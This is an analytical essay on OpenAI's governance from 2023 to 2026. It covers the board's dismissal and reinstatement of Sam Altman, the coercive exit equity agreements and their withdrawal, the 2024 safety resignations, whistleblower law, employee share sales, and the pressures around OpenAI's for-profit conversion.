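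Money also explains the employees' demand better than it explains their threat to resign. If hundreds of people had resigned, OpenAI's shares would have lost most of their value, including the vested shares of those who left. An employee who cared mainly about her equity had good reason to sign but little reason to leave, unless she was sure that Microsoft would make up the loss. On Monday, the public did not know how much Microsoft was prepared to pay. The directors' willingness to test the threat was therefore less reckless than it looked.

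### The board's silence

The directors told the public only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Altman testified that they told him no more than that when they dismissed him, and said they would not explain why. According to the trial coverage by Field and Lopatto, he warned them that announcing the dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop. Nadella also testified that he "never got clarity" about the reasons.

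Others filled the gap in the board's explanation. Fortune (2023) reported that over the weekend OpenAI told its employees the dismissal was not a response to "malfeasance", which ruled out the most obvious justifications without supplying another. Early on Sunday, Microsoft's Kevin Scott emailed colleagues his best understanding of the events. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces part of the email, which began with Sutskever, who had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". Anyone who accepted that version would have seen a personal quarrel in which one side had a vote on the board.

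The directors did have reasons. In her deposition, McCauley agreed that six incidents had contributed to the decision, as Heath reports:

- Altman had dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He had said that OpenAI's internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He had not disclosed that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without a joint safety board review.
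- He had not told the directors before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- He had misrepresented McCauley as saying that Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He had wrongly said that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, did not need a safety board review.

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In a 2024 podcast interview, she said more bluntly that Altman had withheld information for years and sometimes lied outright, until the four directors could no longer believe what he told them.

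Altman testified that he was honest and trustworthy, and that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the board. One of Toner's complaints was that he had not disclosed his ownership of OpenAI's start-up investment fund while he sat on the board as a director without a financial interest. He replied that he had held it temporarily, for tax reasons, and never received any money from it. According to The Standard, Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had always been honest with him. But Musk's lawyer could cite eight witnesses who said that Altman had misled or lied to people.

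Silence plainly hurt the board, but an explanation might not have saved it. Murati, who knew more than almost anyone, texted Altman on Sunday that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive, yet she kept working for his return. She later testified that she had pressed the board for a fuller justification, so she may have found its reasons too weak. Other employees had no chance to judge the board's reasons.

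### Loyalty to Altman and distrust of the board

The employees who signed the letter complained mainly about how the directors had acted. They wrote that "the process" of removing Altman and Brockman had put their work at risk, and an employee could agree with that without admiring either man. OpenAI's lawyers nevertheless used the letter at the trial as evidence of Altman's support among the staff. Some employees were loyal to him, such as the researchers who resigned on the first night.

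Murati shared the board's concern about Altman's honesty. When asked in her deposition whether she had thought him honest by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered, "Not always." She also testified that the board had not followed a process people could trust. She wanted Altman to stay as chief executive because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

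Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed for a similar reason, fearing that the company would fall apart. Her work gave her more reason than most to sympathise with the old directors. Piedmont Exedra reported that after Altman's return she worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". She left after OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of AGI. Sutskever also said he had signed to keep OpenAI from being destroyed.

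Three people who distrusted Altman or shared some of the board's concerns all say they acted to save the company. This is plausible, though it is a more flattering motive than money or fear, and they had years to settle on it. Each new signature made a mass departure more likely, which gave doubters a stronger reason to want the board to give in. A letter started by Altman's admirers could therefore gain hundreds of signatures from people who didn't admire him, so the final number of signatures is weak evidence of how many employees trusted him.

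### Pressure from colleagues and fear of retaliation

After the dismissal, McCauley and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup." Her account is secondhand, and calling people is a normal way for leaders to rally support. Still, it is hard for employees to refuse a request from a former chief executive who may be back within days.

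Employees also posted hearts and the phrase "OpenAI is nothing without its people" online under their own names, so colleagues could see who had joined in. By Monday night only about two dozen people had not signed the letter, and Altman could easily have found out who they were.

The directors already knew of one complaint about retaliation. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a section of Sutskever's memo was titled "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". The memo named Diane Yoon as having attended meetings between Murati and Altman, but Sutskever testified that he never asked her about them. Toner has since said that employees were afraid to cross Altman. Neither the memo nor Toner's statement is an account by someone who signed the letter out of fear, and anyone who did would have good reason to keep quiet. Such pressure probably explains the last hundred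 signatures better than the first five hundred, because a refusal becomes more conspicuous as more people sign.

### How the board lost Murati and Sutskever

Murati's complaints about Altman went back at least to September 2022, when she wrote him a memo about the "chaos and churn" that his changing priorities caused. In 2023 she gave Sutskever most of the screenshots for his own memo. She also testified that Altman had told her something false about the legal department's view of a safety review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Yet she was trying to bring him back within two days of replacing him.

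Murati says there was no contradiction. Her concerns were "completely management related", and she had been asking Altman to lead clearly and stop undermining her. People often complain about managers they do not want dismissed. Toner, however, testified that Murati was "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and had no interest in telling her team how much she had contributed to it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and did not realize that her own position could influence the outcome.

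Murati may never have asked for Altman's removal, and the directors may have assumed that anyone who gave them so much evidence would support firing him. That assumption was probably the board's most damaging mistake. Murati was the board's best witness, because she could have told the staff at first hand why the directors had lost faith in Altman, and they would have had to take her seriously. Instead, she put her name at the top of the employees' letter against the board.

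After Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors could still outvote him, but they had lost the support of the only director who still worked at OpenAI. He testified that he withdrew his support because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". He now blames the board's process, which he said was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. He also told the jury that they had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good". He was partly responsible for the weak preparation. In his memo, he suggested that its readers talk to several employees, but he could not recall discussing this with the other directors. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

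After Sutskever signed the public letter demanding the board's resignation, the other three directors were D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, all from outside the company. Shear, their chief executive, was new to OpenAI, and nobody in its management would argue their case.

### What the directors could have done

The directors could have published at least some of their reasons in a short statement on the first day without exposing Murati, whose screenshots would have identified her as a source. They knew at first hand that Altman had not warned them about ChatGPT's release. Toner learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, and Zilis, who was on the board at the time, testified that all the directors had been extremely concerned. McCauley also knew that she had never said Toner should leave. A lawyer might have advised against publishing these facts for fear of a defamation suit, and employees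 might have been unmoved, since ChatGPT had made the company famous. Toner has said that Altman could always make each incident sound harmless on its own. Describing the pattern might have persuaded more people, but the board would have had to use the evidence it had not checked.

The directors had some reason to think they did not have time to prepare better. Altman had told the board in April 2023 that D'Angelo should leave because of a conflict of interest. Toner testified that D'Angelo did not meet the definition of a conflict that the directors had agreed on, and that Altman and Brockman seemed to be looking for an excuse. In October, after Toner published an article that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, Altman discussed her removal with Sutskever, who at one point supported it. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever together had three of the four votes needed to remove her. A longer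 inquiry would have given Altman time to find the fourth, and each extra interview would have made him more likely to hear of the plan to fire him.

Before signing anything, the board could still have asked Murati whether she would take the job and defend the decision in front of the staff. If she had refused, the board would have learned how weak its position was while it could still change course. The risk was that she would tell Altman. The board could also have found an outside candidate first. It recruited Shear within a weekend, so this was possible, but an outsider would have had the same trouble with the staff on Friday as Shear had on Monday.

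Winning over Microsoft was harder. Fortune (2023) quoted Nadella as saying that week that "surprises are bad," and he later testified that a director should have called him. But a call would not have changed his interests. He wanted to keep together the people who had built the technology, and he had worked closely with Altman for years. He would probably have objected, or asked for a delay that gave Altman time to organise. The board's most useful request would have been for Microsoft to promise not to recruit OpenAI's employees for a few weeks, but Microsoft had little reason to agree.

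The directors had the votes to take the smaller step of suspending Altman during an outside investigation instead of dismissing him. A suspension would have given them a reason to say little in public, and they could have reversed it without humiliation if the evidence turned out to be poor. Altman could still have rallied the staff, but employees would have found it harder to resign over an unfinished inquiry.

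The board could also have negotiated for longer. Its opponents wanted a settlement more than they appeared to. Nadella did not want to hire the entire staff, and Altman testified that he could have had "a much easier life at Microsoft" but returned because he cared about the mission and the people. With a few more days, the directors might have won a promise to publish the investigation's findings, or a seat for a specialist in AI safety. Before the dismissal, they had considered four such specialists, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, but could not agree on any of them, and none joined the new board.

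Delay was also dangerous because customers were already talking to competitors, and researchers who accepted other jobs might not come back. The directors could ignore those losses only if they believed that destroying OpenAI might serve its mission. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) treats that as an open question needing more legal thought. Three part-time directors under threat of lawsuits were poorly placed to settle it in a week.

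### What the board got in return

The old directors kept D'Angelo's seat and also secured an investigation by WilmerHale and a temporary arrangement in which the chief executive had no vote on the board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews.

WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and that its public statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and reasons. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that the review had found they acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). But WilmerHale also found that they had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or giving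 Altman a chance to respond.

The finding that mattered most for Altman was that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This finding is narrow, because a board can have good grounds to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to, and the summary did not address whether this board had such grounds. According to the summary, the board dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety. Several items on McCauley's list do involve safety reviews, but the directors most likely objected to what Altman had told people about those reviews and did not claim that the products themselves were dangerous.

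Nobody outside a small group can check WilmerHale's findings, because OpenAI published only its own summary of them. O'Brien and Hadero wrote at the time that OpenAI had not released the full report, so most readers would have assumed that one existed. According to a later New Yorker account, WilmerHale never wrote one. Field and Lopatto reported that Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the affair was that the public never learned what the firm had found. She has children with Musk and works for one of his companies, so she is not a neutral witness.

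The people who received the findings also owed their positions to the settlement. Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation and then recommended that the board endorse Altman's return. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial. Altman had proposed him as a director before, and she recalled Taylor mentioning how long he had known Altman. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question either man's independence. By the time of the trial, Taylor said that Altman had exceeded his expectations.

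Altman regained his board seat on the day OpenAI announced the inquiry's findings, but some of the changes announced with them addressed the old directors' complaints. The board strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created a committee on the company's mission. The hotline might let a future board hear from employees without relying on one executive's screenshots. But of the directors who had wanted closer supervision of Altman, only D'Angelo remained. The old board's main achievement was the inquiry, and it could not make the full results public.

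### Bad judgement or a weak structure

Legal commentators disagree about how much of this a better board could have avoided. Evan Epstein, who directs a business law centre at UC Law San Francisco, told Fortune during the crisis that people in Silicon Valley tend to neglect governance and that "bad governance can destroy a company". In *Sam Altman, OpenAI, and The Importance of Corporate Governance*, Trautman and Foster (2025) stress that the directors put hundreds of skilled employees and billions of dollars in value at risk, and ask whether a company so prone to internal conflict and unclear accusations can be trusted with AI. On this reading, more experienced directors would have prepared properly or not acted at all.

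David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, defended the old board's purpose, if not its methods. Testifying for Musk at $1,500 an hour, he said that a nonprofit's directors may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, and that they should not accept unreliable information from the chief executive. He was responding to facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume. Even if he was right about the law, a lack of authority was not why the board lost.

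*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* blames the board's structure. OpenAI's nonprofit board had no shareholders and was far removed from the company's daily work, so it may have misjudged how employees and Microsoft would react. Sutskever testified that he had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way, which fits this explanation. The chapter argues that organising OpenAI as a public benefit corporation would probably not have helped, because employees and Microsoft would have had the same equity and power to stop the company from working.

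Toner and McCauley also blame the incentives, writing in The Economist in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). That conclusion is convenient for two directors who might otherwise have to blame themselves. It also goes further than the evidence, because their board made so many avoidable mistakes that the episode is a poor test of what a well-prepared board could have done. OpenAI's structure put the directors in a weak position, and their lack of preparation left them with almost no support when the staff learned of the firing.

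If equity is the problem, a company could change how it pays people. The Harvard chapter considers shares whose number depends on whether the company meets safety goals over, say, three years. An employee with such shares would lose money if she pushed the company to take dangerous risks. But a board that has drifted from its mission could choose safety goals that are easy to meet, and some dangers would appear long after the three years had passed. The chapter also suggests paying people in cash and borrowing the money on unusual terms. With one kind of bond, the company need not repay the debt if it meets its social goals. Another kind is low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which dilutes everyone else's holding. Staff and suppliers would then lose by pushing the board away from the mission, but the company would have to find lenders who would accept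 these terms.

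## Equity and silence agreements as leverage over staff, 2024 to 2026

Equity gave OpenAI's staff a reason to fight their board in November 2023. It also gave the company power over them, because much of their pay came in equity units they could sell only with its permission. In May 2024, six months after Altman's return, leaked documents showed that OpenAI had used this power to stop departing employees from criticising it.

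### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

The journalist Kelsey Piper was the first to report, in Vox on 17 May 2024, that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company (quoted in Willison, 2024). The agreement lasted for life and barred those who signed it from acknowledging that it existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity. Five days later, Piper published the documents behind this threat in an article that North County Cruisers reposted.

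OpenAI's exit papers combined the promise of silence with a general release, in which departing employees gave up legal claims against the company. Companies normally pay for such promises, for instance with severance, but OpenAI offered only the right to keep equity the employees had already earned.

Under the documents that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity, departing employees had 60 days to sign the release before losing their vested units. But in two cases that Piper reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement had to be signed within seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

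OpenAI had set the seven-day limit itself and could extend it without losing anything. According to *OpenAI Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024), the company always did so when somebody challenged the limit. Most people gave in anyway. They had no way of knowing that OpenAI would extend the deadline, and a week is very little time to find a lawyer when millions of dollars may be at stake.

One former employee got a lawyer and declined to sign the first agreement. OpenAI then stopped warning that it could cancel his equity and told him instead that it would shut him out of future tender offers, so he would keep his units but might be unable to sell them. This threat was probably easier to defend in court. A California employment lawyer told Piper that taking back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", whereas the holding company's documents gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could take part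 in a sale. The documents also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero.

Secrecy made both threats more effective. People who had signed could not warn those who left after them, so each had to decide without knowing whether anyone else had refused. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, signed about a year before the story broke. He later wrote that he had done so "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", The Decoder reported.

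### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. He said it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. By refusing, he kept the right to criticise the company and to talk about the exit terms. He still could not say everything he knew, because he had signed confidentiality agreements when OpenAI hired him, according to The Decoder.

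Mowshowitz believes that everyone who left before Kokotajlo had signed. If so, the arrangement held for years because each departing employee valued the money more than the freedom to speak, and it broke down when Kokotajlo was willing to give up the money and OpenAI had no larger penalty to threaten him with.

On 18 May, the day after Piper's first article, Altman posted that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. On 22 May, after she published the documents, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the clause bound both sides. In a memo to former employees, which Mowshowitz quotes from a CNBC report, OpenAI confirmed that they would keep their vested units whether or not they had signed the exit papers. OpenAI also dropped clauses that stopped former employees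 from recruiting their former colleagues.

OpenAI gave way within five days, apparently in large part because of its current employees. Piper's sources described a firestorm inside the company, where staff had assumed that vested equity was as safe as salary already paid. Keeping the threat to cancel it would have worried hundreds of current employees and made recruits doubt the value of their offers, all to control a much smaller number of departing staff. OpenAI also gave up little if, as it said, it had never cancelled anyone's units.

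OpenAI kept its control over tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to include its critics. He also doubted that the memo was legally binding, since OpenAI had not signed new contracts with the people it released. He advised former employees to sell at the next opportunity.

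### What Altman knew

Altman wrote of the equity provision on 18 May, "I did not know this was happening and I should have," and said he was embarrassed. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier.

The signatures make this account harder to accept. Altman signed the holding company's documents on 10 April 2023, and Kwon signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day rule. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, was still signing exit papers with the old terms on 29 April 2024, after the date Kwon gave for the discovery. Piper asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the 2023 documents without Altman's knowledge, and the company did not answer directly.

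Chief executives do sign long legal documents without reading them, so the signature doesn't prove that Altman knew. Mowshowitz also relays the objection that Altman could not have believed all those people were promising lifelong silence in exchange for nothing. This objection is persuasive only if Altman knew about the promises.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge and involvement (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Markov was describing a staff meeting at which Altman denied knowing about the clause, according to Futurism. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but he also had much of his savings in OpenAI equity and said he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. He can testify to what Altman told the staff, but his belief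 that Altman was lying appears to rest on the published documents.

Mowshowitz suggests that the exit agreements may have saved Altman's job in November 2023. He argues that the dismissal might have lasted if former employees had been free to describe their experiences. Their accounts would have helped the board, which was giving the public almost no reasons for its decision. But Murati and Sutskever, who had the most evidence against Altman, still worked at OpenAI and had signed no exit agreements, and they ended up demanding his return. A few more outside critics would probably not have outweighed their demand.

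### The safety resignations of 2024

Kokotajlo left during a wave of departures from OpenAI's safety teams. William Saunders had resigned in February from the superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. Asked why, he answered "no comment", according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Exodus* (2024). In May the team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, also left. Leike said publicly that safety had come second to new products. The policy researcher Gretchen Krueger resigned the same month and called for better decision-making, accountability and transparency. She also warned that technology companies could weaken their critics by dividing them.

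By August 2024, nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left over several months, according to an estimate that Kokotajlo, a former employee, gave Fortune (2024). The departures that were named included most of the team's best-known people.

OpenAI did not honour its computing pledge after the superalignment team's leaders resigned. In 2023 it had pledged a fifth of its computing power to superalignment, but the team received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to a New Yorker investigation that Tech Brew summarised in 2026. Rosie Campbell testified that the company had disbanded two safety teams by the time she left at the end of 2024, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. In September 2024 OpenAI created a mission alignment team to promote its founding purpose. It later disbanded that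 team and moved the seven members to other work, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported.

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together unless the board met specific demands. The safety researchers who resigned in 2024 left one at a time over several months, and mostly explained their reasons afterwards. OpenAI could not have kept them all by making one concession, and once they had left, they could no longer threaten to withhold their work. The company's one clear concession in this period, on exit terms, followed the publication of documents that alarmed the remaining staff. Outsiders did learn from the resignations that people with inside knowledge had lost confidence in the company, and some of those who left used their new freedom to campaign for changes across the industry.

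### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of them came from OpenAI. Only five of the thirteen still worked at either company, and four of those five stayed anonymous. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. It contained no threat and no deadline, and asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

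1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could raise concerns with the same bodies or in public as long as they protected trade secrets.
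4. They would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

Companies have moved furthest on the first principle. OpenAI had already withdrawn its one-sided non-disparagement clauses, and in October 2024 Anthropic promised in its safety policy not to impose any that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Neither step guarantees former staff of a private company the right to sell their shares. On the second principle, OpenAI had set up its anonymous hotline in March 2024, but a company hotline is not the independent body proposed in the letter.

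The third principle is hard to judge from outside. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive a few weeks after she had opposed a new product and warned about risks to children. OpenAI says the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The public evidence does not settle who is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining staff will draw their own conclusions. No leading company is known to have fully accepted the fourth principle, which would require companies to give up the most control.

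### What whistleblower law now covers

The letter's signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were legal. California's general whistleblower law, for example, covers employees in every industry, but only when they have reasonable cause to believe that the information they report discloses a violation of the law, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains.

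SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models, partly closes the gap. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. Under the text on FindLaw, a developer may not use a contract or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report the danger, even if it breaks no law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

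Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must send the employee who reported a concern monthly updates and give officers and directors quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Such reports could give a board the independent information that OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023.

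However, the protection is narrow. Under the definition in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025), a risk is catastrophic only if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to a California Assembly analysis. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* warns that limits like these could discourage employees with reasonable concerns from speaking. The executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 might have struggled to use the new law, because worries about a product's effect on children do not clearly meet the 50-casualty threshold. SB 53 also does not protect anyone who goes to the press.

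European law is broader on that point. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the bloc's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and employers cannot make people sign away its protections. It also protects public disclosure in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger to the public is imminent. But the report must concern a breach of the Act, and it is less clear how much the directive helps a researcher working in San Francisco.

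The United States has no federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and it would count a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger as a violation, even where no other federal law applies. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

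### How selling shares changes the cost of leaving

Staff at the largest AI companies have gained more freedom from share sales than from any of these laws. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, reported. OpenAI's sales have grown quickly since 2024, according to Walter (2026), in *OpenAI-Aktie*:

| OpenAI share sale | Amount | Company valuation | Buyer |
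|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | $1.5 billion | $157 billion | Outside investors |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Outside investors |
| August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI itself |

More than 600 current and former employees took part in the October 2025 sale, so the average seller received nearly $11 million. OpenAI had raised the limit from $10 million to $30 million per person, and about 75 people sold the maximum, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Those 75 received about a third of the money. Someone who has received $30 million can afford to resign on principle in a way that Kokotajlo could not. Former employees could sell in the latest two rounds, which suggests that OpenAI has generally kept its word, though it still decides when to hold a sale and who qualifies.

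A tender offer can also help a company keep its staff. In October 2025 OpenAI was still competing with Meta's nine-figure offers to researchers, and reporter.gr's *OpenAI* described the sale as a way to retain them. An employee who can turn shares into cash without resigning has less reason to join a competitor for the money. Staff also had to hold their shares for two years before selling, which gave them a reason to wait.

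New awards then give people something else to lose. In August 2025 The Verge reported that OpenAI would pay special bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, in some cases worth millions of dollars, in instalments over two years. Suppose an engineer sells all her vested shares for $5 million and the company then grants her another $4 million in stock that vests over four years. If she leaves after one year, she keeps the $5 million and a quarter of the new grant but gives up $3 million. That is a strong reason to stay, but unlike under the old exit terms, she loses pay for work she has not yet done, and she loses the same amount whether or not she criticises the company afterwards.

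Anthropic's listing in November 2026 went further, because its shares now have a public market. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. At the offer price of $83, someone with 10,000 vested shares could sell $83,000 worth on the first day and another $290,500 worth after the results. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* shows that these early releases apply to both current and former employees and follow dates and financial results set out in the prospectus. Even before the restrictions end, the company therefore has much less room to choose who can sell than it would have in a tender offer.

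Anthropic has kept some control over when employees sell. After those first two opportunities, most must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. American rules require at least 30 days between making a plan and selling, and Anthropic is extending the wait to 60 days for many of its staff. The policy is meant to prevent insider trading, but it also stops employees who fall out with management from selling at once. If they quarrel in public while they wait, they may drive down the price of their own shares. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that the stock fell by as much as 10% before the market opened on its second day, as investors worried that insiders would sell.

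Some employees at other companies are also becoming able to sell their shares. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* reported that SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's AI company xAI, listed in June 2026 and let most earlier shareholders sell in stages, though Musk has to wait 366 days. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing the same month but has not set a date. Until it lists, its former employees need the company's permission to sell their equity.

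## Deadlines, vetoes and lawsuits over OpenAI's conversion, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI could hardly have listed its shares under the ownership structure it adopted in 2019. Investors in the for-profit company could claim profits only up to a cap, and the rest belonged to the nonprofit. The caps were generous. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told colleagues in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, according to court documents reviewed by GeekWire. But by late 2024 OpenAI expected to need much more money than it had foreseen, and it said that investors providing that much wanted ordinary shares.

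On 27 December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan, known internally as Project Watershed, to turn its for-profit into a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and fund work in health care, education and science. Microsoft could block the plan by refusing its consent. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could try to stop it in court, and Musk had already sued. Investors had given OpenAI deadlines for completing the conversion.

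### The investors' deadlines

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports, the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. On 31 March 2025 the Japanese technology group SoftBank announced that it would lead an investment of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. The investors would pay $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December. If OpenAI had not finished its conversion by the end of 2025, the total would fall to $20 billion.

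| Money at stake | Deadline | Consequence of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| $6.6 billion, raised in October 2024 | October 2026 | Investors could reportedly ask for repayment |
| $30 billion, due in December 2025 | 31 December 2025 | The payment would shrink to $10 billion |

Missing both dates could have left OpenAI with $26.6 billion less to spend. The $20 billion from the SoftBank group was about as much as OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. Without that money, OpenAI would have kept the shares it had planned to issue in return, and it could have tried to sell them to somebody else. It might also have had to repay the other $6.6 billion, much of which it had probably already spent.

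SoftBank might not have enforced its deadline over a short delay. By October 2025 OpenAI's staff were selling shares at a valuation of $500 billion. At that price, the shares that SoftBank's group could have bought for $20 billion were worth about $33 billion, so the group would have given up a bargain by cutting its investment. But buyers were paying that price partly because they expected the conversion to go through, and SoftBank might have been glad to invest less if it hadn't. The threat was therefore more credible if the conversion failed than if it was a few weeks late. GeekWire describes a stricter condition than the one SoftBank announced, under which the financing could not proceed at all without the conversion.

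The deadline also helped Microsoft and the two attorneys general, who had not set it. They could keep talking into 2026 with little to lose, while OpenAI risked losing money if they did, so their consent became more valuable to OpenAI as the end of the year approached.

### Microsoft's veto

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, and Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, testified that it had "zero voting rights". But it could veto some decisions under the 2019 partnership agreement, which listed "Major Decisions" that OpenAI could not take without the partners' approval. These included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Approval took a majority of the limited partners (the outside investors), weighted by contribution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so no majority was possible without it. Wetter testified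 that turning the for-profit into a public benefit corporation counted as a Major Decision.

Microsoft also had a tolerable fallback. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that Microsoft was prepared to abandon the talks and rely on its existing contract, which gave it access to OpenAI's technology until 2030. Refusal would have hurt OpenAI sooner, but it would also have hurt Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in a company that would then have struggled to raise money.

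OpenAI could make refusal less attractive to Microsoft by involving regulators or by campaigning in public. In the same month, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. They had considered both asking federal regulators to review the contract and running a public campaign. The two companies responded with a joint statement that they were still talking and hoped to keep working together.

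An antitrust complaint could not have secured SoftBank's money in time, because regulators take years over such cases. But it could have damaged Microsoft well beyond this one contract. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Microsoft's wider business, and a complaint from Microsoft's most prominent partner would have been valuable evidence. Microsoft had reason to doubt that OpenAI would file one, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft for most of its computing power. There is no public sign that OpenAI did. News that OpenAI executives had discussed a complaint could still put pressure on Microsoft without anyone having to make a threat.

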